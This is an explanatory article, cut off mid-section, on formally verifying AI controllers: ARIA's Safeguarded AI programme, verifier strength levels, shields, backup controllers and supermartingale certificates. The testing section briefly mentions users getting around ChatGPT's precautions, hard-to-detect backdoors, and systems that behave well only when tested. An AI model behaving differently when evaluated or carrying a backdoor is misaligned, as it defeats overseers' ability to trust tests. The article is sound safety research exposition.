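# Training AI agents that provably satisfy a formal specification within a world model

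## What has to be proved, and the British programme that asked for it

Engineers have long proved properties of the controllers that steer aircraft and run industrial plants. Research on provably safe AI agents extends this practice to controllers produced by machine learning. Researchers try to produce an agent that does its job well, together with a proof that its behaviour meets a written safety requirement. An outsider should be able to check the proof without trusting the agent or its makers. The proof holds only for a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings, and it often establishes only a limit on the probability of failure. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, offered £18m through its Safeguarded AI programme for work that included this problem. The programme's director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, was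 also first author of the 2024 paper that set out the framework.

### A controller for a power grid

A program that keeps a power grid in balance might read the frequency, the demand and the charge left in the batteries every five minutes, then decide how much stored power to release. Its *policy*, which control engineers call a *controller*, is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A *world model* is a mathematical description of what may happen after each action and how likely each outcome is. The standard simple kind is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. A *specification* formally defines acceptable behaviour, for instance by requiring that the probability of a blackout within fifteen minutes be at most one in a thousand. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves, bounds or estimates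 how far the policy satisfies the specification in the world model.

In a toy version, the grid has three states: normal, strained and blacked out. At each step, a normal grid becomes strained with probability 0.02 and otherwise stays normal. Under a policy that releases battery power at once, a strained grid recovers with probability 0.99 and blacks out with probability 0.01. The verifier works backwards from the deadline. With one step left, a strained grid blacks out with probability 0.01 and a normal one cannot black out. With two steps left, a normal grid blacks out by the deadline with probability 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. With three steps left, which is the full fifteen minutes, that probability is 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0002, or just under 0.0004, so the policy passes. If a policy instead let a strained grid black out with probability 0.1 at each step, the result would be just under 0.004,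 and the policy would fail.

Real grids have far too many states for this arithmetic, and the policy may be a neural network that nobody can interpret. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann concedes that a closed-form proof that such a network keeps a grid stable may be unattainable. She hopes instead to use certificates, mathematical objects that prove a property and are much easier to check than to find.

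### Why testing is not enough

The grid's operator could instead run the controller in simulation and count the blackouts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) accept in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests can produce quantitative estimates. They give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That conclusion is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without a failure. The usual 95 per cent upper confidence limit is about three failures per million miles. To show a rate below one in a billion miles with the same confidence, the car would need to drive about three billion miles without a failure.

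A bigger problem than mileage is that the inference holds only while road conditions resemble those in the test. Human drivers, for example, may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Adversaries make matters worse because they look for inputs that the testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. A system that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test.

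A proof covers every case in the model, including those nobody thought to test. The model also makes it possible to check requirements on outcomes, such as "no blackout", which depend on how the grid responds. Without it, a verifier can check only requirements on inputs and outputs, such as a cap on how much power the controller may release at once.

Dalrymple and colleagues add an analogy from civil engineering. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This supports theory in general more than it supports formal proof, since bridge builders also rely on load tests and generous safety margins. The paper treats testing and proof as methods to be used together, with proof becoming necessary as systems grow more dangerous.

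### The formal definition

The paper's appendix defines the four parts mathematically. *A* is the set of actions, *S* the set of world states and *O* the set of observations. For any set *X*, Δ(*X*) is the set of probability distributions over *X*, and P(*X*) is the set of its subsets.

- A policy is a function π : (*O* × *A*)\* × *O* → Δ(*A*). It takes the whole history of observations and actions, with the latest observation, and returns a probability for each possible next action.
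- A world model is a function *m* : *S* × *A* → P(Δ(*O* × *S*)). For each state and action it returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state.
- A specification is a function ψ : Π × *M* → [0, 1], where Π is the set of all policies and *M* the set of all world models. It gives each policy a score between 0 and 1 in each model.
- A verifier is an algorithm *V* : Π × *M* → P([0, 1]) that computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*). Its result is a set of numbers, such as an interval.

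A *guaranteed safe AI system* consists of the four together, ⟨π, *m*, ψ, *V*⟩, provided that the verifier's result for π and *m* falls in a permitted set. For the grid, ψ could be the probability of a blackout within fifteen minutes. If the verifier returned the interval from 0 to 0.0004 and the permitted set ran from 0 to 0.001, the condition would be met.

The world model returns a *set* of distributions because its builders may not know the exact probabilities. For example, they might know only that a normal grid becomes strained with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03. The model then includes the whole range, and the verifier must account for the worst value in that range, which raises the figure in the toy case to about 0.0006. A Markov decision process is the special case in which each state and action has a single distribution and nothing is hidden from the agent.

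The score has a ceiling because Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, after which it has nothing to gain by optimising further. Much of machine learning instead describes good behaviour with a reward function, which can be unbounded. With an unbounded reward, a system can always gain more by optimising harder.

The paper's informal definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and the limits on risk to come, ideally, from collective deliberation. The formal definition includes neither requirement. A policy verified against an inaccurate model of a grid can still meet it, so whoever relies on the guarantee needs separate grounds for believing the model. The formal definition also doesn't restrict how the policy is produced. The policy may be a network that nobody understands, trained in any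 way, as long as the verifier can establish the result.

### How strong a verifier

Verifiers differ a great deal in what their results are worth. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier offers |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly chosen contents, for wider coverage |
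| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: a tool adapts its inputs to the system's responses, trying to fool it |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: the tool also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Level 6 combined with white-box fuzzing, so that the likeliest trouble comes first |
| 8 | Level 7 with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run |
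| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They ask for level 8 or above. Level 8 is the lowest level at which a result is meaningful when the operator needs it. A level 7 verifier would eventually reach the correct answer, but every real run stops before then, and nobody knows how far off the answer is at that point.

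Suppose three verifiers check the grid controller against a limit of 0.001 on the probability of a blackout in the model. The first proves that the controller never causes a blackout, so the probability is zero. The second gives a sound bound of 0.0004. The true probability may be much lower but cannot be higher, so the controller meets the limit. The third gives an estimate of 0.0004 that converges on the true probability as computing time grows. The true probability could still be 0.003, which would breach the limit. At level 8, the estimate comes with a formula that bounds its present error. If that error is at most 0.0002, the true probability is at most 0.0006, and the controller meets the limit.

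The paper is slightly inconsistent here, because its informal definition also admits an "asymptotic guarantee", which levels 6 and 7 provide. A footnote on verifiers that never finish describes estimates that become more accurate with time, but the accompanying formula mistakenly makes the set of possible values grow rather than shrink.

Level 10 matters less than its rank suggests. If a computer can check the proof, people need to trust only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. Finding the proof is the hard part. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that finding one took highly specialised labour even for simple properties of ordinary software, and they expected AI to take over much of that work.

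### The call of April 2025

ARIA divided its £59m Safeguarded AI programme into three technical areas: tools for writing models and specifications, machine learning, and applications. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's call for proposals dated 2 April, covered machine learning, Technical Area 2 (TA2). ARIA planned to keep a very capable AI system, too dangerous to deploy directly, in a secure box and use it to produce narrower controllers with proofs about them. Only controllers that passed a check of their proofs would leave the box. ARIA called the whole apparatus a "gatekeeper".

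The call had four technical objectives. Under *world-modelling*, AI assistants would help experts write human-auditable formal models of their field, consistent with current science, and build specifications on top of them. *Coherent reasoning* meant drawing correct conclusions from such a model efficiently. Because exact reasoning may take too long, ARIA suggested using neural networks to approximate the answer or to guide an exact search. In *safety verification*, a verifier would judge whether an action or plan is safe, and reject it if the probability of a violation exceeds a threshold. ARIA was open to proof certificates for this, and to estimates whose guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. On the paper's own scale, such an estimate falls short of level 8 until someone supplies an error bound for a finite run.

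The fourth objective, *policy training*, is to make the agent itself. ARIA first called it "Guaranteed RL Policy training" and asked only for a finite-horizon guarantee. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. By April 2025 ARIA had dropped RL from the name and wanted good performance at the task and a backup policy as well as a finite-horizon guarantee of safety.

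Performance has to be in the list because safety alone can be cheap. A delivery robot that never leaves its dock runs into nobody.

A finite-horizon guarantee covers a stated number of steps or length of time. The toy grid shows why the claim must state the horizon. The better policy has a blackout probability of 0.00098 over six steps, which is within the limit, but 0.00118 over seven, which exceeds it. If a small risk recurs at every step, the total risk will exceed any limit below 1 over a long enough period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again, shut down or move to a safe mode. Shorter periods also make verification easier, but the risk still accumulates across renewals. A half-hour guarantee with a limit of one in a thousand, renewed around the clock, allows an almost 5 per cent chance of failure each day.

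The backup policy takes over when verification fails. ARIA wanted it to carry stronger guarantees across a wider variety of situations, and accepted that it would do the task less well. Switching the agent off is often not an adequate backup, since a grid still needs balancing and a moving car still needs steering. In setting the objective, ARIA was mainly interested in harm that the AI system itself would cause, which seems to exclude damage from a storm that no controller could have withstood.

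ARIA intended all this work to challenge the claim that, even if someone could specify real-world safety, "it wouldn't be economically competitive" to train a system whose solutions provably meet the specification. It aimed to produce verified controllers that beat unverified rivals, such as language models running in a loop as agents, on both performance and robustness. Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued that a developer pays for thorough testing again with each new system, whereas specifications and verification tools, once built, serve many systems. That is plausible for the tools but less so for world models, since a model of the grid is of little help to a hospital. Only a trial could have shown whether the approach was economically competitive.

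### The award that ARIA never made

ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024), published that August, sought people who might found or join a single British non-profit to do all the work. A call in April 2025 offered £1m in total to up to five teams, each with one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the second-phase call of 25 June, invited bids for the main award, £18m to one organisation, with a deadline of 1 October. By then ARIA had funded a handful of teams to prepare.

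Bidders had to show at least £3.6m in conditional commitments from other sources, and ARIA reserved the right to reject every bid. It barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly, because it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards, and it feared misuse if the research succeeded.

On 28 November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, so a dedicated team seemed worth much less, "because we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". He already thought it more likely than not that no bidder would win, and when a colleague asked why they should not stop at once, he agreed to stop. ARIA had already required the bidders to forecast how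 much general progress in AI would improve their results anyway.

The explanation fits some of the objectives better than others. General-purpose models that get better at mathematics and programming will also get better at writing world models and finding proofs. It is less obvious that they will produce a method for training a controller with a finite-horizon guarantee and a sound backup, and Dalrymple spoke only of "many" capabilities. The cancellation also left the economic doubt unresolved, because ARIA dropped the experiment before anyone had run it.

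### The turn to cybersecurity

The £18m went to the tooling side of the programme. In May 2026 Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out a plan to build an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work, along with applications to show its value, starting with cybersecurity. She cited the speed of AI progress and said that a timely international agreement to let powerful AI reach the world only through gatekeepers had become less likely. She therefore shifted the programme's aim from building consensus for that approach to making society more resilient.

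ARIA changed the applications accordingly. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page as of June 2026, it dropped a planned second round for energy networks, supply chains and other physical systems. It explained that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. In ARIA's documents up to the cancellation, "TA2" means machine learning, but since May 2026 it has meant applications, which used to be TA3.

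ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, as of November 2026, invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, under stated assumptions about the attacker. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate partner tries to break what they build. The American defence research agency DARPA ran an earlier programme, HACMS, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

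Software still fits the 2024 framework. One of the paper's examples is translating code from C to Rust, where the world model consists only of constraints on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do. A grid needs a much fuller model that includes weather and customers. Ammann still sees the harder case as a later goal, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller certified as a whole. The tooling budget also continues to support some of the mathematics for it. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed two such projects as active, one at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents, led by Alessandro Abate, and one at Birmingham on certificates for random systems, led by Mirco Giacobbe.

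## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield and a backup controller

One way to make an untrusted policy meet a specification is to check each action before it takes effect. A *shield* is a component between the agent and the environment that removes or replaces actions that would break the specification. The proof then has to cover only the shield and the world model, so the policy can be a neural network of any size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to construct a shield automatically for an agent that is still learning.

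### How to build a shield

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Within those rules, the agent should learn to save energy.

The engineer first writes the rules in *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements about sequences of states. "Always" (G) means that a formula holds at every step, and "next" (X) that it holds at the following step. "*p* until *q*" (*p* U *q*) means that *q* holds now or at some later step, and that *p* holds at every step before then. The tank's level must satisfy G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is

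G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. A matching formula covers the switch from closed to open.

This kind of shield enforces only *safety* rules, whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps. Many "until" requirements are not pure safety rules. For example, "the valve stays closed until the level falls below 50" also requires the level to fall below 50 eventually, and no finite record can show that it never will.

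Software then translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that follows events step by step and enters an error state if the rule is violated. The engineer supplies a second automaton, an abstraction of the environment, which describes how the water level may change. It needs no probabilities, but it must be an *over-approximation*, which means it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.

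The algorithm combines the two automata into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. The environment picks each observation, the controller picks each action, and the controller wins if play never reaches an error state. To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes any state from which the environment could force play out of the remaining set, until there are no more to delete. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the controller can follow the rule forever.

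The shield allows an action only if every outcome possible under the abstraction lies in the winning region. It therefore blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. At low levels, it holds the valve open until the tank contains 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed while up to 3 litres drain away.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds at every step as long as the environment stays within the abstraction. If the real tank gains 3 litres in a second, which the abstraction rules out, the guarantee no longer applies. The paper also proves that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if that action would have a positive probability of leading to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far.

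### Filtering choices or correcting them

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. The agent then has fewer actions to learn about, but it must be able to handle a list that changes from step to step. Alternatively, the shield can check the action after the agent chooses it and replace it only if it is unsafe. This works even with a policy that can't be retrained. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

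When the shield replaces an action during training, the agent must still score the action it originally chose. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the rejected action or crediting it with the reward that the replacement earned. Under both schemes, the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested shielding in a two-player version of the game Snake. Shielded agents did better during training in every case. With the shield removed, however, most of their policies behaved less safely than policies trained without one, even when the agents had been penalized for choosing blocked actions. An agent may not learn to avoid a mistake if it never experiences the consequences.

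Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five small problems.

| Task | Time to build the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid with walls and bombs | 2 seconds | No violations, and faster learning when the agent ranked three actions |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | No violations; only an agent that ranked three actions, without punishment, found the best route |
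| Car driving round a block | 2 seconds | No crashes, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| The submarine game Seaquest | Not reported | No violations of the oxygen and surfacing rules, and no change in performance |
| Water tank | Under 1 second | The best policy, reached sooner than without a shield |

The car's shield needed little computation because it used only information about which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The learning agent also used the car's position and heading.

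### Giving the agent a risk budget

Often no policy can reduce the risk to zero. Suppose a vehicle is in one of three states: Clear, Near (close to an obstacle) or Crash, which is permanent. In Clear, going fast leads to Near with probability 0.2 and going slow with probability 0.05; otherwise the vehicle stays in Clear. In Near, going fast leads to Crash with probability 0.05 and otherwise to Clear. Going slow leads to Crash with probability 0.01, to Near with 0.50 and to Clear with 0.49. The vehicle starts in Clear and takes three steps, and its probability of crashing during them must be at most 0.004.

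Working backwards gives the risk of each move if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

| Steps left | Fast in Clear | Slow in Clear | Slow in Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0034 | 0.001225 | not reachable at the start |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

A simple probabilistic shield compares each of these figures with the limit. Going fast at the start risks 0.2 × 0.015 + 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0034, so the shield allows it. If the vehicle is still in Clear, a second fast move risks 0.002, so the shield allows that too, and going fast in Clear on the last step adds no risk. But a policy that always goes fast in Clear and slow in Near has a total risk of 0.2 × 0.015 + 0.8 × 0.002 = 0.0046, which is over the limit. The shield misses this because each check assumes that the agent will be careful from then on, while this policy goes fast again whenever the vehicle is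 in Clear.

The shield can fix this by carrying the remaining risk forward as a budget. The vehicle starts with 0.004. If it goes fast, it lands in Near with probability 0.2, and the shield must reserve at least 0.015 for that case. That uses 0.003 and leaves 0.001 for the other 80 per cent of cases, so the budget in Clear is at most 0.001 / 0.8 = 0.00125. A second fast move has a risk of 0.002, so the shield refuses it. If the vehicle had gone slow first, it would have had about 0.0034 left and could have gone fast at the second step. Whether a fast move is allowed in Clear therefore depends on what the vehicle did earlier, so the shield cannot decide by checking the current state alone.

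*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) turns this idea into a general method. The method adds the budget to the state, and with each action the agent declares a budget for every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and each must be at least β(*s*), an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from that state. Since the expected budget never rises and a crash requires a budget of 1, the probability of a crash cannot exceed the starting budget. The agent may also choose actions at random. In the example, tossing a coin between fast and slow at the second step adds 0.00125 to the risk on average, bringing the total to exactly 0.004.

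The bound β must be at least as high as the true probability. Value iteration, the usual way to compute such probabilities, approaches them from below, so stopping it early would let the agent take more risk than allowed. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that also gives an upper bound. In five test environments, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05, their agent stayed within the limit throughout training and testing. It also earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for learning under a constraint. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly where the safe route was a long detour.

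The method can only be used when the probabilities that matter for safety are known. *ProSh* (2025) removes that requirement by learning an estimate of the risk under a backup policy, but its guarantee then depends on the estimate's accuracy, and its theory focuses mainly on deterministic environments.

### Switching to a backup controller

A shield can also hand control to a *backup controller*, the cautious second policy that ARIA asked for. Control engineers call this arrangement the simplex architecture. Könighofer and colleagues describe a version called model predictive shielding. Before each action, the shield checks whether the backup could still get the system to a permanently safe region within *k* steps. If not, the backup takes over. This interferes more than an ordinary shield, which lets the agent choose any safe action, but it needs only one safe policy, the backup's.

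The proof of the switch has three parts. Let *R* be a set of safe states.

- From every state in *R*, the backup controller keeps the system in *R*, whatever the world model allows to happen.
- The check passes an action of the main controller only if every possible outcome lies in *R*.
- The check finishes before the next action is due, and the backup acts if the check fails or runs out of time.

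If the system starts in *R*, it then stays there by induction, so the main controller needs no proof of its own. The shield treats an inconclusive check as a failure, so an incomplete verifier reduces performance but not safety. The backup must handle every state in which it might receive control, so testing it only from easy starting states is not enough.

Where some risk is unavoidable, the check must instead show that the total risk of taking the action and then switching to the backup is within the remaining budget. In the three-state example, the backup is to go slow everywhere, and 0.0034 is the risk of making one fast move and then switching to the backup. The budget must not reset to 0.004 when the main controller regains control, because that would repeat the error of the step-by-step check.

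Replacing one shield with another raises a similar question. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Their shield treats everything beyond the range of the robot's sensors as unsafe. When new obstacles appear, the old shield stays active until the robot reaches a state from which the new one can keep it safe. They prove that the robot then always has a safe action, as long as no obstacle moves.

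### Monitors derived from a proof

The shields above work on finitely many states, but speed and distance vary continuously. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer reason about such quantities with formulas. Könighofer and colleagues credit Fulton's group with the first verifiably safe learning for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. The engineer writes the model and the safety requirement in differential dynamic logic, which covers both differential equations and program steps, then uses a theorem prover to prove that the model meets the requirement. The proof's conditions for a safe action become a monitor that a computer can evaluate while the agent runs.

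For example, suppose a car's brakes slow it by at least *b*, and every *T* seconds the agent decides whether to accelerate at rate *A*. At speed *v*, acceleration is safe if the distance *d* to a stationary obstacle satisfies

*d* > *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/2*b*.

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next decision, and the last is the braking distance after it. At 20 metres per second, with *A* = 2, *b* = 5 and *T* = 0.1, the car needs about 42.8 metres. This one inequality covers every speed and distance, whereas a grid would need a separate entry for each cell.

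The proof doesn't cover a car whose brakes are weaker than *b*, so a second monitor has to compare the observed motion with the model. Fulton and Platzer later allowed for several candidate models, each with its own proof, and used data collected at runtime to choose between them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu, Platzer and colleagues, 2025) keeps one proof and adjusts bounded parameters within it. In the car example, one such parameter could be the strength of the brakes.

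These monitors need inputs such as speed and distance, which engineers had to define by hand. Researchers later trained a detector to find the relevant objects in images. The system's safety then depends partly on the detector, although the researchers' constraints allow for some detection error.

### When no safe action is left

In the three-state example, a vehicle in Near with two steps left faces a risk of at least 0.015, so no action meets the 0.004 limit. Könighofer and colleagues fall back on the safest action available, which keeps the system running but no longer enforces the limit. The risk budget avoids this problem by setting aside 0.015 for Near before the vehicle gets there. Shields that look only *k* steps ahead can also let an agent reach a state where every action is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the next decision, which makes this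 less common but does not rule it out.

Safe actions can also run out because the environment breaks an assumption. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) tests this on a simulated mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, and the original specification assumes that the two never coincide. In deployment they did coincide, and every action then broke a rule. Agents with fixed shields never met the target specification in the deployment tests, even if their shield had secured full compliance in training.

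The adaptive method detects a broken assumption, pauses the agent, rewrites the specification and builds a new shield. It achieved 100 per cent compliance. In a version of Seaquest modified so that oxygen ran out faster than the specification assumed, a hand-crafted shield and a fixed shield built from the original specification succeeded in at most 1 per cent of cases. The adaptive shield and a fixed shield built in advance from the repaired specification succeeded in every case.

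The 100 per cent figure measures compliance with the repaired specification, which requires pumping only when there is no methane. This repair is sensible for a mine, but the algorithm weakened a safety requirement while the system was running, so anyone who relied on the original guarantee no longer has it. An operator would want to decide in advance which requirements the software may relax. In Seaquest, the method kept the oxygen rule and relaxed only the goals of reaching divers.

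### Overcautious shields

A classical shield blocks any action that could eventually lead to a violation, however small the probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a corridor with slippery cells and a pit. One agent had a 12.5 per cent chance of falling in, within the limit of 20 per cent, but the classical shield allowed only 2 per cent of its actions. Two of the paper's own shields, which take the agent's earlier choices into account, allowed 94 and 97 per cent and still guaranteed the limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, these two shields were as restrictive as the classical one.

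Looser step-by-step shields can be far too permissive. In a power-management task that limited the probability of failure to 1 per cent, one such shield allowed every action, and the probability of failure was 47.9 per cent. The two new shields kept it to 1 per cent while allowing 79 per cent of actions, compared with 77 per cent for the classical shield.

Heck and colleagues also prove that, in general, no shield of this kind can guarantee a probabilistic limit without interfering with some safe policy. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent left or right, each side offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the probability of death must not exceed 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action on only one side, whether left or right, is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it on both sides always kills the agent. Because the shield only has information about the side where the agent has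 landed, it must block the fatal action on at least one side, which interferes with a policy that was already safe.

Their solution starts with a strict shield and gradually permits more of the choices that the agent has tried, as long as the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. Permitting a choice early leaves less of the allowed risk for later choices, which might have been more useful. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this guesswork by making the agent declare beforehand how it will divide the risk.

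### Abstractions too large to solve

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model. Ten quantities with ten values each give ten billion states. The largest test Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran, Pacman, had just over 100,000 states after they left out the coins, which do not affect safety. The largest model Heck and colleagues used had 87,000 states, and their slowest shield handled about 900 queries a second on it.

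Könighofer and colleagues compute the shield during operation, which avoids building the whole table. While a robot travels down a corridor, the software analyses only the situations it could meet at the next junction. They give no upper limit on how long this takes, so the robot must be able to wait.

Corsi and colleagues build a shield for a robot whose field of view contains 400 cells, any of which may hold an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every arrangement would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games, so they solve one game per cell in advance and combine the results as obstacles come into view. This was up to five times faster than rebuilding the shield each time. It still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, but the model's time step was a tenth of a second, so a real robot would sometimes have to stop and wait. A finer grid makes a shield less cautious, but it raised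 the preparation time from about 3 minutes to 19, and the robot still sometimes got stuck.

### Rules for language-model agents

Nobody has a usable abstraction of everything a language-model agent can affect through e-mail, databases and the web. Researchers have therefore kept the temporal rules and mostly applied them to the agent's own actions. A typical rule would forbid the agent from issuing a refund until it has verified the customer's identity.

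*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath et al., 2025) translates such rules into logical formulas and constrains the output as the model generates each action. Its system, Agent-C, reached 100 per cent conformance and 0 per cent harm across several benchmarks, and was at least as useful as agents with other guardrails. *VIGIL* (2026) checks each action against the whole history of the run, using a single query to a solver for logical constraints. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks the agent's complete plan before any of it runs.

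Rules about the order of actions are much easier to enforce than rules about a water tank. An agent that may not issue a refund can refrain, so a safe action is always available and there is no game to solve. But the guarantee is narrower. Perfect conformance shows that the agent followed the rules about its tool calls, but it is little evidence that the refund was deserved or that the identity check was reliable. To prove that no customer loses money through an error, a verifier would need a model of the customers, the bank and the other software.

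## Training a controller together with its proof

A shield corrects an unproved policy while it runs. The alternative is to train the policy together with a certificate that covers everything it can do in the world model, so no extra component has to check its actions. These certificates generalise Lyapunov functions, which control engineers have long used to prove that a system settles into an equilibrium.

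### From Lyapunov functions to supermartingales

Suppose a cleaning robot moves along a row of tiles numbered 0 to 6. Its charger is on tile 0, and tile 6 is the top of a staircase. On a dry floor, every step takes the robot one tile closer to the charger. The tile number is then a *Lyapunov function*, meaning that it is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. A robot that starts on tile 4 can never visit tile 5, and it reaches the charger in four steps. An engineer can prove this by checking one step from each tile, without tracing whole paths.

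On a wet floor, each step takes the robot one tile closer with probability 0.8 and one tile further away with probability 0.2. The tile number no longer falls at every step, and repeated steps away could take the robot to the stairs. So a certificate can require only that some quantity falls on average.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, defined such a certificate for policies that must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. If the required probability of success is *p*, a *reach-avoid supermartingale* is a continuous function *V* that gives each state a number, subject to four conditions:

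- *V* is at least 0 in every state.
- *V* is at most 1 in every starting state.
- *V* is at least 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state.
- There is a fixed ε > 0 such that one step lowers the expected value of *V* by at least ε. This must hold in every state outside the target where *V* is at most 1/(1 − *p*).

If the robot starts on tile 1, the function *V*(*k*) = 3^(*k* − 1) meets all four. It equals 1 at the start and 243 at the stairs. From tile *k*, the expected next value is 0.8 × 3^(*k* − 2) + 0.2 × 3^*k*, which is 13/15 of the current value. The smallest expected drop is 2/15, on tile 1. The certificate therefore proves that the robot reaches its charger with probability at least 1 − 1/243, or about 99.6 per cent.

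An example with *p* = 0.99, which puts the unsafe threshold at 100, shows why the conditions are enough. Suppose we track *V* during a run and hold its value fixed once the system reaches the target or *V* reaches 100. The average of this value over all possible runs starts at 1 or less and never rises. If a fraction *q* of runs reached 100, they alone would contribute at least 100*q* to the average, so *q* is at most 1 in 100. Each step before the value is fixed lowers the average by ε, and the average cannot fall below zero, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε. A run therefore ends at the target or the threshold with probability 1, and at least 99 per cent of runs end at the target.

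The certificate's bound on the probability of failure can be loose. The robot's true probability of reaching the stairs is 3/4095, or 0.07 per cent, but the certificate's bound is 0.41 per cent. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), by Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, gives a tighter bound. If each step reduces the expected value to a fraction γ of the current value, and the system needs at least *N* steps to reach the threshold, the failure bound can be multiplied by γ^*N*. For the robot, γ is 13/15 and *N* is 5, so the bound falls to 0.20 per cent.

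### The training loop

A person can guess a certificate for a world with seven tiles. For a neural policy in a continuous space, Žikelić and colleagues train one network to choose actions and another to compute the certificate *V*.

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a first policy, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for entering an unsafe state.
2. The second network learns a candidate *V*. Its output layer can only produce non-negative numbers, so the first condition holds automatically.
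3. A verifier checks the other three conditions over the whole state space.
4. If it finds states that violate a condition, it adds them to the training data. Both networks train again, and the verifier repeats the check on a finer grid.
5. The loop stops when the verifier finds no violations or time runs out. After a timeout, the result is "Unknown".

The training step can be imprecise without invalidating the proof. It estimates the expected next value of *V* by sampling a few random disturbances, and this estimate may be wrong. The verifier instead divides the possible disturbances into small cells, takes an upper bound on *V* in each, and weights the bounds by probability, so its figure may be too high but is never too low.

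*Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) uses the same loop to prove stability. If time runs out, its method returns no policy.

### Covering the points between grid points

A continuous space has infinitely many states, but the verifier can compute the expected drop at only finitely many of them. It bounds the drop at the rest using a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant 5, moving the input a distance of 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.05.

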